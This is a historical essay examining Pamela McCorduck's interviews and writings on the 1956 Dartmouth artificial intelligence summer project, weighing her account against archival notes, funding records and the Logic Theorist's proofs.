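# Pamela McCorduck's account of the 1956 Dartmouth conference and the founding of AI

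## How McCorduck gathered the founders' memories, 1973 to 1979

A small group of researchers from universities and industry spent some or all of the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, discussing how a machine might do the things that count as intelligence in people. The project was called the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence, though Pamela McCorduck calls it the Dartmouth Conference. The funding request sent out the year before gave the field its name, and most histories of the field start there. Much of what those histories repeat comes from McCorduck, who interviewed nearly all the main participants in the 1970s and published *Machines Who Think* in 1979.

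Her story centres on four men. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, organised the project with Marvin Minsky of Harvard. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked between the RAND Corporation in California and the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (later Carnegie Mellon University), brought the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. In *Pamela McCorduck*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, she called these four the founding fathers and gave the working program as one reason. Her selection leaves out Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had signed the funding request with McCarthy and Minsky.

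McCorduck (1940–2021) was a novelist. She came to California from England as a child and studied English at Berkeley, where she worked on *Computers and Thought* (1963), an early collection of AI papers edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman. In the mid-1960s she was Feigenbaum's assistant at Stanford. She then studied writing at Columbia and published two novels in London. In 1969 she married the computer scientist Joseph Traub, who in 1971 became head of Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, where Newell and Simon were the leading figures. She took a job teaching English at the University of Pittsburgh. She therefore had ties to Feigenbaum, one of her sources, and to Newell and Simon's department before she began interviewing people for the book.

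### A history instead of a novel

McCorduck's memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), gives the fullest account of how the book came about. She and Traub were spending the summer of 1973 at Stanford. She had finished a novel and wanted a new project, and she heard from Feigenbaum that McCarthy had more or less crash-landed in a remote part of Alaska, where rescuers had found him only by chance. She first thought of writing a novel about these unusual people, then a history, which looked easy because she could interview a few of them and splice the interviews together. She raised the idea with Traub on 4 July and with Feigenbaum five days later. When she doubted that she knew enough, Feigenbaum told her to worry less about detailed analysis than about the genealogy of the ideas and the personalities.

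(In her foreword to the 2004 edition she puts the Alaskan landing in the early summer of 1974. The memoir's date is probably the right one. It fits the reading and fund-raising that she describes for 1973 and 1974, and she quotes her journal for the lunch that followed.)

That lunch was with McCarthy, at the Stanford Faculty Club. He told her that it was too soon, because the field's major ideas had not yet emerged, and that he had a mathematical subject that would make a better book. She replied that she was not a woman in search of a project. They talked for nearly four hours, with McCarthy mostly telling stories, and at the end he muttered that it was her time to spend. His objection was reasonable, and he may never have dropped it. Years later, at an anniversary of his Stanford laboratory, he remarked that the existing histories weren't very good. Her reason for starting at once was that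 the field's founders were alive and could tell her about it.

McCorduck needed money for travel and for a typist to transcribe the tapes. The Office of Naval Research found the project interesting and said it would think about it. The National Science Foundation said much the same, but added that she was only a writer, not a trained historian of science. She answered that many historians would soon be studying such a new field, and that she was writing for the general reader. The National Endowment for the Humanities, which had a programme for work combining the sciences and the humanities, turned her down fastest of all. Then an anonymous donor gave her some money. She suspected Newell or his colleague Raj Reddy, but they denied it, and she learned only that the donor was at MIT. After publication she discovered that it was Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had a private foundation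 and liked what he called crackpot ideas.

A library description of her papers contradicts her on this. According to the description, which appears in the entry *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-* in SNAC, an online directory of archival collections, a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities paid for the interviews. Her own account is first-hand and detailed, and she gave it twice in 2019, in the memoir and to Fridman. The library description is unsigned, and a cataloguer might have mistaken an application among the papers for an award. However, she was looking back some forty-five years, and it's possible that the endowment relented later and she forgot. Her account seems more likely to be right, but correspondence from the time would be better evidence than either.

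If Fredkin did pay, one of the people McCorduck interviewed was also funding the interviews. His anonymity removes most of the concern about bias, since she could hardly favour a patron she couldn't identify. But she did know that the money came from within the circle she was writing about.

### The interviews

SNAC dates the interviews to 1974 and 1975 and lists thirty-six people. They include all four founders and Cliff Shaw, who programmed the Logic Theorist. Also on the list are I. J. Good, Donald MacKay and Donald Michie from Britain, and two of the field's best-known critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. McCorduck's coverage of the summer of 1956 was very good. In a 1977 conference paper, she named ten men as the proposers of the summer project and their invited guests, and all of them except Trenchard More are on the interview list.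 She also interviewed Alex Bernstein of IBM, who had visited briefly to talk about his chess program.

Nobody on the list speaks for the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the summer project. An account based on these tapes would therefore present the applicants' view of the project, with very little about why the foundation funded it.

McCorduck gave her interview transcripts and research material to Carnegie Mellon's archives in 1978, and the collection includes audio cassettes of the interviews, according to the university's obituary, *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity* (Aupperlee, 2021). On her web page for the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck adds that the archives also have working drafts of the book. The archives still hold this material as the Pamela McCorduck Papers, according to *Carnegie Mellon University*, the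 university's entry in CHSTM's guide for historians of science. Readers can therefore, in principle, check the book's quotations against the original interviews.

In May and June 1979 McCorduck recorded a second set of interviews, which is easy to confuse with the first. She interviewed several Stanford figures, including Feigenbaum, for the Charles Babbage Institute, a computing archive at the University of Minnesota. Although Feigenbaum was one of her main witnesses, he makes a small mistake in *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the Collection*, where he describes his Babbage interview as one she did for the book. By the archive's dates, it took place about four years too late for that.

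She went on to tell the Dartmouth story in print four times:

- the 1977 paper, which she gave at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence at MIT
- *Machines Who Think* (1979)
- the 2004 edition, for which she added a foreword, timelines and a 30,000-word afterword to the original text
- the memoir of 2019

The first two are closest to the tapes. By 2019 she was relying on her memory of other people's recollections, usually with her journal to help her but sometimes without it. In the Fridman interview, for example, she could not recall whose lecture had first interested McCarthy in thinking machines, only that the name was in her book.

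McCorduck first presented her history of the field at the 1977 meeting, to an audience made up in good part of the people it described. The meeting's announcement listed Woody Bledsoe as general chairman, Reddy as program chairman and Fredkin as chairman of local arrangements (IJCAI, 1976). She had interviewed all three.

### What the witnesses could tell her

The method's great strength was its timing. Most of the men McCorduck interviewed were in middle age and at the height of their careers, and they gave her hours of their time. In 2004 she described their answers as spontaneous and provisional. All four founders have since died, so the interviews can't be repeated. She could also ask one witness about another's story. Feigenbaum, her first interviewee, told her about a now-famous remark Simon had made to a class in January 1956. When she repeated it to Simon, he laughed in disbelief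 and asked whether he had really said that. He didn't remember the remark, and she rightly printed it as Feigenbaum's story.

The events were by then almost twenty years old, and the founders' memories had gaps. In the 1977 paper McCorduck admits that no one was quite certain how the organisers had come into contact with Newell and Simon. She offers two possibilities: Oliver Selfridge of MIT had given a talk at RAND that greatly impressed Newell, and Minsky was a consultant there. She also reports that McCarthy wouldn't swear he had never heard the phrase "artificial intelligence" before he used it. Both points matter, because the first concerns how half of her founders came to be there and the second concerns the name of the field. To her credit, she left them open. Hindsight is a less visible problem. Someone who is asked in 1975 what he was trying to do in 1956 already knows which of his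 ideas worked, and will find it hard to keep that out of the answer.

Besides interviewing the founders, McCorduck quoted from the proposal, worked through the technical papers (some of them, she says, in tears of bewilderment), and found that Simon had kept nearly every document he could from the period. Other papers from the summer also exist. The *Directory of Box A*, a list of Ray Solomonoff's papers, includes notes he made on particular days in July and August 1956, with the speakers' names. If a recollection and a dated note disagree about who was present, the note should take precedence. The recollections may well be the only evidence, though, of what people thought of one another.

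While McCorduck was writing, Newell and Simon were her neighbours and friends, but her other two founders, McCarthy and Minsky, lived far away. In her memoir she describes Simon stopping at her house in Pittsburgh almost every week, on his walk home, for a glass of sherry. They talked about Proust, languages, painting and his colleagues. From the autumn of 1976, Newell and Simon and their wives also belonged to an eight-person discussion group that she had started, which met once a month. She had known McCarthy since the 1960s and liked him very much, but he was in California, and she had to travel to Massachusetts to see Minsky. This imbalance is a reason to be careful wherever McCorduck has to choose between Simon's version of an event and somebody else's.

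McCorduck writes that Newell, Simon and Reddy at Carnegie Mellon were willing to go along with her project, if only to keep her busy so that she would not pull Traub away from Pittsburgh. This is her own guess at their motives, made long afterwards and perhaps half in jest. But they had a reason to want her contented, because she was openly unhappy in the city and Traub was rebuilding a department that had lost several of its stars. This doesn't mean they told her anything untrue, but their cooperation wasn't simply a judgment of the project's merits, and she could not have found it easy to write a book that they would hate.

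### The ancient wish

McCorduck's book places the interviews, which cover events from the 1950s onward, within a much older story: people have always wanted to make intelligence outside the human skull, and the computer finally made it possible. Her 1977 paper starts with Homer, whose smith-god Hephaestus builds golden attendants with understanding in their hearts, and with the Second Commandment, which forbids graven images. McCorduck draws two attitudes from these sources. The "Hellenic" attitude is curious, enthusiastic and generally at ease with the idea of artificial intelligence. The "Hebraic" attitude is that the idea is fraudulent, wicked or even blasphemous. She had borrowed the terms from Matthew Arnold's *Culture and Anarchy*, a Victorian work of criticism she had read in her first year at university, though she realised this only much later.

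In the same paper, McCorduck calls the division between Hellenic and Hebraic attitudes arbitrary as far as the actual work goes. Her counterexample is Ramon Lull, a thirteenth-century Christian mystic who tried to build a reasoning device and saw nothing impious in it. She adds that one may call the Hellenic attitude progressive or irresponsible, and the Hebraic one backward or responsible, according to taste.

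The founders don't seem to have thought in these terms. When Fridman asked McCorduck whether they had wanted to forge the gods, a phrase from her book, she said she didn't think so. Newell and Simon wanted to simulate human thought, and Minsky just thought it was a really cool thing to do. Feigenbaum told her when the book came out that he considered all the early material baloney, though ten years later he had changed his mind. The frame is therefore an interpretation that she brought to the interviews as a student of literature, rather than something she learned from them. But it has a large effect on the Dartmouth story. If people had been dreaming of thinking machines since Homer, a summer meeting of about ten researchers becomes the point where the dream turned into science, which is roughly how she introduced the subject in 1977.

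In the 1979 edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck groups four chapters on the forerunners, from early automata to the first attempts to model the brain, under the heading "Beginnings". Chapter 5, "The Dartmouth Conference", opens the second part, "The Turning Point". It runs to twenty-two pages, and a longer chapter on the work of Newell, Shaw and Simon follows it. In her summary of chapter 5, McCorduck claims that the conference drew together assorted projects that shared the same general assumptions, that everyone was there, and that it served as "a rite of tribal identification" that set patterns for later research and personal relations.

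"Everyone was there" is true only if one has already decided who belongs to the group. Feigenbaum was not there, and neither was the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse. By McCorduck's own account in 1977, Zuse had been thinking about machine intelligence since the war and was shocked to learn what the Americans had done. Interviews can support the claim that the summer set the pattern for personal relations, because people remember whom they met and whom they resented. Showing that it set the pattern for research would require following the papers and grants of the next ten years, since participants are not the best judges of their own influence.

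The frame also gave McCorduck a ready way to classify objections. In 2019 she wrote that she had completely shared the AI researchers' optimism, and that the only adversaries they could see then were the scoffers and sceptics who said it could never be done. She could not explain why she had failed to see that AI was a human endeavour and would bring ordinary human flaws with it.

The admission is honest, but it slightly misdescribes the book. In her 1977 paper she mentions opponents who thought AI undesirable as well as those who thought it impossible. In a late chapter of the 1979 book she asks whether anyone should create AI at all, and discusses Weizenbaum's moral case against handing certain tasks to computers. In November 1974 she wrote in her journal about a talk with Simon on whether machines that shared human values should be allowed to replace people, an idea she did not reject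 out of hand. So she had heard that creating AI might be wrong or dangerous, but she had no category for dangers unrelated to sacrilege, such as careless or self-interested people using a technology that works. By 2004 she was calling the risks real and scary, and still thought them worth taking.

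## The proposal and the summer at Dartmouth, 1955 and 1956

In her 1977 paper, McCorduck describes the thinking machine as an idea whose time had come. Computers existed, scientists had begun to think in terms of information rather than energy, and some were trying to describe the mind mathematically. McCarthy proposed to his friends that everyone working on such questions, "all ten of them", meet for the summer of 1956, which he thought could bring real progress. Minsky, Rochester and Shannon agreed that it might not be a bad idea and applied with him to the Rockefeller Foundation. McCorduck was speaking beside people who could correct her, as ML Anthology's *IJCAI 1977* (1977), an online index of the proceedings, lists Minsky, Selfridge and Simon as her co-authors for the session.

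The foundation's own file shows a slower and more deliberate start. Grace Solomonoff, Ray Solomonoff's widow, drew on it for her history of the summer, *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. McCarthy first approached the foundation in February 1955. In June he and Shannon met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, to discuss what kind of proposal might succeed and who might come. Morison was very unsure there would be money for something so visionary. McCarthy went ahead anyway, and the four men sent their proposal on 2 September.

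McCarthy remembered the recruiting differently. In 2006 he wrote that he and Rochester had brought in Minsky and Shannon during the summer of 1955, when he was working in Rochester's department at IBM (McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*). But Shannon had already gone with McCarthy to see Morison in June. Shannon may have agreed to sign only later, but he looks like McCarthy's first ally, and an obvious one, since McCarthy and Minsky had both spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories.

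In an earlier note, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled hearing of a successful summer study that RAND had run on some defence topic, and thinking that several people working full time on AI for a summer might make similar progress. McCorduck's paper leaves this out. McCarthy wrote the note from memory, eight years after McCorduck's book was published. He did not interview anyone or look at documents, remarking that "a historian is required for that."

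### What the four men proposed

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men. They based the study on the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They also listed seven topics.

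1. Automatic computers: existing machines might be too slow and small to imitate the higher functions of the brain, but the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.
2. Language: much of human thought might consist of manipulating words by rules, so that to generalise is to admit a new word together with rules for using it.
3. Neuron nets: how to arrange simplified neurons so that they form concepts.
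4. The size of a calculation: trying every possible answer to a problem is inefficient, but measuring the inefficiency requires a theory of complexity.
5. Self-improvement: a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and some schemes for this deserved study.
6. Abstractions: what kinds there are, and how a machine could form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity: creative thinking might differ from competent thinking by a dose of randomness, with intuition to guide it.

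McCorduck told her 1977 audience that they might be tempted to laugh at the summer's goals, but that nobody had really expected to get through the whole agenda. The proposal's wording supports her, since the four men hoped for a significant advance on "one or more" of their problems.

Each of them also described what he would work on. Shannon wanted to apply information theory to computers and models of the brain, for instance to find out how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, and he warned that he might not stay for the full two months. Minsky planned a machine that would learn to act in a changing environment by forming abstractions about its own actions. Rochester wanted to make programs original, partly by using randomness, and McCarthy meant to study how language relates to intelligence. These were four separate research programmes, and anyone reading them in 1955 could have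 guessed that the group would have trouble working on one thing.

(One of these plans has recently changed hands. Hertog (2026), in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, quotes McCarthy as hoping to have a model of "such a machine" almost ready for programming by summer 1956. The sentence comes from Minsky's statement, and the machine is his learning machine.)

### Why McCarthy chose the name

McCorduck calls the proposal the first official use of the term "artificial intelligence", though her memoir dates the naming to 1956, a year too late. McCarthy explained his choice of the term in the 1987 note. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, *Automata Studies*, which came out in 1956. Shannon wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian and later complained that few of them dealt with making machines behave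 intelligently. So when he had to name the summer study, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", declaring the goal openly and leaving no room for retreat.

The proposal fits this story. In it the four men describe the book as still in preparation, with the even plainer title "The Theory of Automata". Shannon signed the proposal, although he had kept that kind of language out of the book. Grace Solomonoff, following the AI researcher Nils Nilsson's history of the field, writes that McCarthy also wanted to keep clear of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. McCarthy doesn't mention this motive in either of his own accounts. Newell and Simon, who were at Dartmouth, disliked the name he chose, and Trenchard More, another participant, said in 2006 that he had never cared for either word in it.

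### Thirteen thousand five hundred dollars

McCorduck reports that the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, but not how much the organisers had requested. Sources disagree on the requested amount. It is $15,000 in McCarthy's 1987 note, $14,000 in Hertog, and $13,500 in the proposal itself.

In the proposal, McCarthy and his colleagues asked the foundation for $13,500. They budgeted $7,200 for six salaries, $1,400 for two graduate students, $2,400 for travel and rent, $850 for secretarial and organisational costs, $600 for additional travel and $550 for contingencies. These items add up to only $13,000. Either they added wrongly, or someone mistyped an item when transcribing the document for Stanford's website. The figure to use is $13,500, because that is the total they gave the foundation.

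McCarthy probably arrived at his mistaken figure of $15,000 by doubling the grant. He remembered the $7,500 correctly, and in 2006 he wrote that the foundation had given half of what they asked for. The true share was about 56 per cent. He had looked at the proposal again in the 1970s, since McCorduck describes him laughing over it and suggesting that, with a few names and dollar amounts changed, it might still get a serious reading. But by 1987 he was relying on memory. Hertog's figure of $14,000 appears to be rounded.

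McCarthy blamed the shortage of money for what went wrong. It is the first reason he gives in his 2006 essay, and he told Grace Solomonoff that the grant was far too small to keep the whole group there all summer. Yet in 1987 he doubted that they had spent the full $7,500. Both could be true if people heard that money was short and made other plans, so the project never had to pay them. But the organisers had expected IBM and Bell Laboratories to pay for their own staff, so a small grant can't explain why Rochester and Shannon didn't stay longer. McCarthy's other two explanations are better. The money came through only in December, when most people had already arranged their summers, and the participants all had their own research agendas, which he thought was the main reason.

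Morison told McCarthy that the new field was challenging in the long run but still hard to grasp clearly. The foundation was willing to make only "a modest gamble" on it.

### Who came, and when

On 26 May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven people and the time each would spend at Dartmouth. Two attendees, Ray Solomonoff and More, kept notes, which Grace Solomonoff used to work out what actually happened.

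| Person | McCarthy's plan in May | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Whole summer | Stayed throughout |
| Ray Solomonoff | Whole summer | Stayed for nearly all of it |
| Minsky | Whole summer | Stayed for most of it |
| Julian Bigelow | Whole summer | Led a discussion on 15 August |
| Donald MacKay | Whole summer | Did not come |
| John Holland | Whole summer | Did not come |
| Shannon | Four weeks | Heard Solomonoff's talk on 10 July |
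| Rochester | Four weeks | Came, but sent More in his place for three weeks |
| Selfridge | Four weeks | Came and led a discussion, date unknown |
| Newell and Simon | First two weeks | Came for a few days |

Ray Solomonoff estimated that the project lasted roughly eight weeks, from about 18 June to 17 August, although histories often say six. His dated notes, which begin on 22 June, support his estimate, and he gave the last talk on 17 August.

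Grace Solomonoff slightly overstates attendance when she writes that Minsky, McCarthy and her husband, Ray, were the only three who stayed the full time. More took attendance for two weeks, and for the whole of the first week, 16 to 20 July, he lists only Tom Etter, McCarthy, Ray Solomonoff and himself. Seven people came the following Tuesday, including the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. By Friday there were three, and Minsky and Solomonoff were not among them. McCarthy was the only organiser present on all ten days.

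Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote a famous checkers program, left a draft talk on the history of the field (Samuel (1983), in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*). In a passage near the end, the writer recalls that few people were at Dartmouth the whole time, "perhaps Minsky and me, perhaps only me". The writer can hardly be Samuel, who was a visitor. The passage reads like a reply from McCarthy that Samuel pasted into his file, and More's attendance sheets suggest that "only me" was close to the truth. The list of names that follows is less reliable, because someone has added Herbert Gelernter, who did not attend.

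McCorduck's claim that "everyone was there" is only partly right. The ten men she named in 1977 as proposers and guests all came, and all appear on Ray Solomonoff's list of those present. But his list has twenty entries (one is just "Shoulder's friend"), and she left out Ashby, McCulloch and the mathematicians John Nash and Abraham Robinson, among others. Some people who mattered were not on Solomonoff's list either. Von Neumann, for example, was already ill with the cancer that killed him. After the summer, McCarthy listed forty-seven participants, visitors and others interested in the subject.

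Her "all ten of them" has a similar problem. The organisers wanted to fill ten places, but on neuron nets alone they named nine researchers already at work, plus the mathematical biologist Nicolas Rashevsky's group "and others". McCorduck may have meant the phrase as a joke, but it confuses the size of the meeting with the size of the field. The people who came to Hanover were also never all there at the same time. Daily sessions drew between three and about eight people.

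### No joint project

The group had the top floor of the mathematics department to itself. On most weekdays someone led a discussion, usually about his own work. One afternoon they looked up "heuristic" in the dictionary.

McCarthy tried to find a common problem. On 7 August he asked people about working on chess, possibly with an IBM 704 computer, and Ray Solomonoff wrote down their reactions. Bigelow was tolerant of the idea. Shannon was interested in chess but doubted that it had much to do with artificial intelligence, and Samuel thought checkers would work just as well. Selfridge and Rochester were willing to go along with McCarthy, though Rochester would have preferred to have a machine solve problems from a probability textbook. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted more interest in his own idea, geometry. The project was by then in its last two weeks, and nothing came of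 McCarthy's suggestion.

They never produced a report either. Minsky had recommended Solomonoff to the other organisers partly because he was constantly filling notebooks, and his notes might provide most of the report. The notebooks survived and are now by far the best evidence of what happened.

McCarthy already expresses disappointment in McCorduck's book, where he tells her that everyone was stubborn about pursuing the ideas they had brought with them and that he saw no "real exchange of ideas" (2004 edition, p. 114). In 1987 he wrote that there had been no real joint work, and he said much the same at an anniversary conference in Hanover in July 2006, where five of the 1956 participants spoke. Ray Solomonoff, writing at the time, was blunter. He listed among the benefits of the summer that he had learned "how poor most thought in this field is".

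Others enjoyed the conference. Samuel told McCorduck that it was very interesting, stimulating and exciting, and in his 1983 draft he doubted that such a small group could ever again influence AI so much. More's notes were positive too, and he felt that many of the others had influenced him. People seem to have reacted differently because they had hoped for different things. McCarthy didn't get the summer of collective work he wanted, but Samuel had come only for a short visit and enjoyed the company.

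Solomonoff said in 2006 that he had gone to Dartmouth hoping to convince everyone of the importance of machine learning. In a filmed interview that year he recalled that McCarthy had expected them all to get something going by the end, and then he burst out laughing. Hertog thinks Solomonoff was laughing at the absurdity of imagining AI as a reality. He was more probably laughing at the schedule, because at the anniversary conference he predicted that really smart machines were not far off.

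### What came out of it

McCarthy was too harsh about the exchange of ideas, and one of the best counterexamples involves him. Solomonoff asked him how one could extrapolate a long sequence of symbols that described events in the world. The next day McCarthy asked him to imagine wandering through an old house and finding a computer that was printing out his sequence and was about to print the next symbol. Wouldn't he bet that it would be right? Solomonoff wrote a long note on this in July 1956 and concluded that the idea might work. It helped lead him to algorithmic probability, a theory of prediction that gives the most weight to the shortest programs able to produce the data. In his 1987 note, McCarthy wondered whether the summer had any direct scientific influences besides the ones he could recall, and he seems not to have known about this one.

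Solomonoff in turn influenced Minsky, who arrived with a background in neural networks and abandoned them for methods that manipulate symbols. Minsky later wrote for a memorial page that Solomonoff's ideas had completely replaced his own earlier approach. People tend to be generous in memorials, but he repeated the claim in conversation the following year.

The first result McCarthy did recall was Minsky's geometry machine. A program that looks for a proof by working backwards from the theorem soon has far too many possible intermediate steps. Minsky proposed giving the program a diagram, so that it would try to prove only statements that were true in the diagram. If a step required two angles to be equal and they plainly weren't, the program would drop it. Minsky told McCorduck that he had sketched the search procedure and simulated it by hand in an hour or so. The notes from 1956 support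 the recollections. On 7 August Rochester liked Minsky's ideas but thought they weren't yet concrete enough to start on, and on 13 August Minsky presented the geometry machine to the group. Rochester took it back to IBM and gave it to Gelernter, a new physics PhD who started work there in September. Gelernter had a working prover by 1959.

Lisp came out of the same project at IBM. At Dartmouth, Newell and Simon explained how their program stored logical formulas as list structures, in which each item carries a link to the next, so that a formula can grow, shrink or contain other formulas while the program runs. McCarthy thought this was a great idea but disliked IPL, the language they had built around it. He wanted to add list operations to Fortran, IBM's new language for scientific calculation, and as a consultant on the geometry prover he persuaded Gelernter's group to do so. The group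 contributed the essential idea of making "cons", the operation that builds a list, a function, so that its result could go straight into another operation. But their language did not allow recursion, in which a function calls itself, which is the natural way to process lists that contain lists. McCarthy had already invented conditional expressions, which let a function choose between cases and so stop calling itself at the right point. He concluded that Fortran was unsuitable and started on Lisp in the autumn of 1958.

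## The Logic Theorist and the quarrel over credit, 1956

In January 1956 Edward Feigenbaum was in his last undergraduate year at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and taking a graduate course from Simon on mathematical models in the social sciences. He told McCorduck that Simon walked into the first class after the vacation and announced, "Over Christmas, Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." The students looked blank. When they asked what he meant by a machine, he put a pile of manuals for the IBM 701 on the table and told them to take one home. Carnegie had no such computer. Feigenbaum read the manual straight through, like a good novel. McCorduck printed the story verbatim in 1979 and again in her 2019 memoir.

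Simon laughed in disbelief when McCorduck repeated Feigenbaum's story to him, and he never became sure it was true. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life* (1991), he retells it with the words "if, indeed, I did say that", and adds that he should have named Cliff Shaw as an inventor too. But a letter Simon wrote in the same month as the class makes Feigenbaum's version easy to believe. On 3 January 1956 he told the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot that he and Newell had made great progress on their chess-playing machine, except that for the moment it was a machine for discovering proofs in logic. If he was calling it a machine in letters, he could well have done so in class.

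The Christmas date is only roughly right. Simon dates the breakthrough to Thursday 15 December 1955, when he first worked through a proof by following the program's rules as literally as a computer would. This date is better supported than most in the Dartmouth story, because he based his account of that autumn on a memorandum he wrote in July 1957.

The thinking machine of January 1956 was therefore a procedure, which Simon carried out himself in place of a computer. By the time he wrote to de Groot, he had found proofs for about twenty-five theorems this way. Later that month, he and Newell wrote the program's rules and the contents of its memory on index cards. One evening they gathered in the business school with Simon's wife, the couple's three children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, and some graduate students. Each person held a card and acted only when the routine above theirs called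 on them.

McCorduck correctly says in her memoir that no program was running yet. She also suggests that the inventors learned from the family's performance that their scheme would work. By Simon's dates, he had already known that for several weeks, so the performance was more of a demonstration.

### How the program looked for proofs

Newell had started with chess, after hearing Oliver Selfridge talk at RAND in 1954 about a program that recognised patterns. In October 1955 he and Simon decided to try geometry instead, and by early November they had moved on to logic, because geometry needs diagrams and they didn't know how to make a computer see one. Simon had *Principia Mathematica* on his shelf. In this work of 1910–1913, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, and its second chapter proves several dozen theorems about "or", "not" and "implies"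 from five axioms:

- 1.2: (A or A) implies A
- 1.3: B implies (A or B)
- 1.4: (A or B) implies (B or A)
- 1.5: (A or (B or C)) implies (B or (A or C))
- 1.6: (B implies C) implies ((A or B) implies (A or C))

A definition, numbered 1.01, makes "p implies q" an abbreviation for "not-p or q".

The Logic Theorist started from the theorem and worked backwards, looking for something already known that would yield it. Applying the axioms to one another in every possible way until the theorem turned up would soon have produced too many combinations to search. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) describes the methods of the 1956 version. In substitution, the program looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that becomes the goal when its letters are replaced by other expressions. In detachment, it looks for a known statement of the form "A implies the goal" and then tries to prove A.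 Chaining applies when the goal is itself an implication, "p implies r". If the program knows that p implies q, it tries to prove that q implies r, and if it knows that q implies r, it tries to prove that p implies q. Detachment and chaining both replace the goal with a new and ideally easier one.

The proof of theorem 2.01 needs only substitution. The theorem states that (p implies not-p) implies not-p, meaning that a statement that implies its own denial is false. The program substitutes not-p for A in axiom 1.2, (A or A) implies A, to get (not-p or not-p) implies not-p. By the definition of implication, "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p", which proves the theorem. In *Executable Archaeology*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Shrager (2026) describes running a 1963 version of the program on a modern computer, where it found this proof after trying two substitutions.

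Newell and Simon called such rules of thumb heuristics, a word Newell had picked up as a student from the mathematician George Pólya. Heuristics save much searching but don't guarantee a solution. Newell, Shaw and Simon explained that their program could never prove theorem 2.13, "p or not-not-not-p", although it is true and *Principia* proves it. A truth table, which checks every combination of true and false, would settle any theorem in the chapter mechanically. They ruled out such methods because they wanted the program to imitate a person who has no sure method and has to discover a proof.

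### Thirty-eight theorems and a letter to Russell

The program's most famous proof, of theorem 2.85, uses all three methods. The theorem states that ((p or q) implies (p or r)) implies (p or (q implies r)). Working backwards, the proof goes like this:

1. By the definition, the last part of the theorem, "p or (q implies r)", means "p or (not-q or r)". Axiom 1.5 yields this from "not-q or (p or r)", which is "q implies (p or r)". By chaining, it is therefore enough to prove that ((p or q) implies (p or r)) implies (q implies (p or r)).
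2. Theorem 2.06 states that (A implies B) implies ((B implies C) implies (A implies C)). With q for A, "p or q" for B and "p or r" for C, its second half is exactly the new goal. By detachment, it is enough to prove that q implies (p or q).
3. That is axiom 1.3 with different letters.

The computer took less than five minutes to find this proof, which is much simpler than the one in *Principia*. Simon sent it to Russell in September 1957. His letter cites theorem 2.05 for the second step, apparently by mistake, since only 2.06 gives the goal directly. Russell replied that he was delighted. The year before, he had written that he wished he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand".

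Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote up the proof with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the paper. McCorduck writes in her memoir that the journal declined to publish anything co-authored by a computer program. But according to Simon, the editor, Stephen Kleene, objected that proving one more theorem with the outdated methods of *Principia* was no accomplishment. Simon's version deserves more trust because he was one of the people Kleene turned down, and the reason he gives doesn't flatter him.

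The program is usually said to have proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter, a figure from a paper that Newell, Shaw and Simon gave in 1957. They ran those experiments on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, using a later version of the program than the one they described in 1956. For each theorem, the program could use all the earlier ones, including those it had failed to prove. Theorem 2.85 comes after these 52 in the chapter.

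Until recently no computer had run the 1956 version. David Moews transcribed the published listing, repaired it and ran it on the same 52 theorems. It proved 40, two more than the 1957 version, but this doesn't make it the better program, because nobody knows how long the 1957 version was allowed to search. Some of the repairs were substantial. One routine never stopped because it kept trying to replace a letter with an expression containing that letter. The program could also report that it had found a proof but couldn't print it. Still, Moews and Shrager have shown that the design was largely sound before it ran. Simon exaggerated only mildly when he wrote that after December 1955 they knew precisely how to write the program.

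McCorduck goes further in her memoir, listing the ability to learn first among the program's outstanding characteristics. The Logic Theorist could store a theorem and use it later, which is learning of a sort. But in the 1957 experiments it was given all the earlier theorems anyway, so proving a theorem added nothing to what it could use later. Simon told Russell in October 1956 that he and Newell were extending the program towards learning. A year later, after they had done so, he reported striking improvements.

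### "An actual working program"

McCorduck's memoir says that Newell and Simon received their invitation to Dartmouth "as an afterthought". The timing offers a simpler explanation than a slight, since the organisers finished their proposal at the end of August 1955, before Newell and Simon had turned to logic. In his 1987 note *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy couldn't recall whether he had heard of them while planning the summer. By 26 May 1956 he had listed them for the first two weeks. In 1977 McCorduck suggested Selfridge and Minsky as possible links. Selfridge seems more likely, since his talk had started Newell on this work and he was in touch with the organisers.

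In the memoir, McCorduck writes that the other guests had ideas about how to achieve artificial intelligence, but Newell and Simon came with "an actual working program". Moews and Shrager cite the 2004 edition of the book for the stronger claim that this was the only working, intelligent program presented at the conference.

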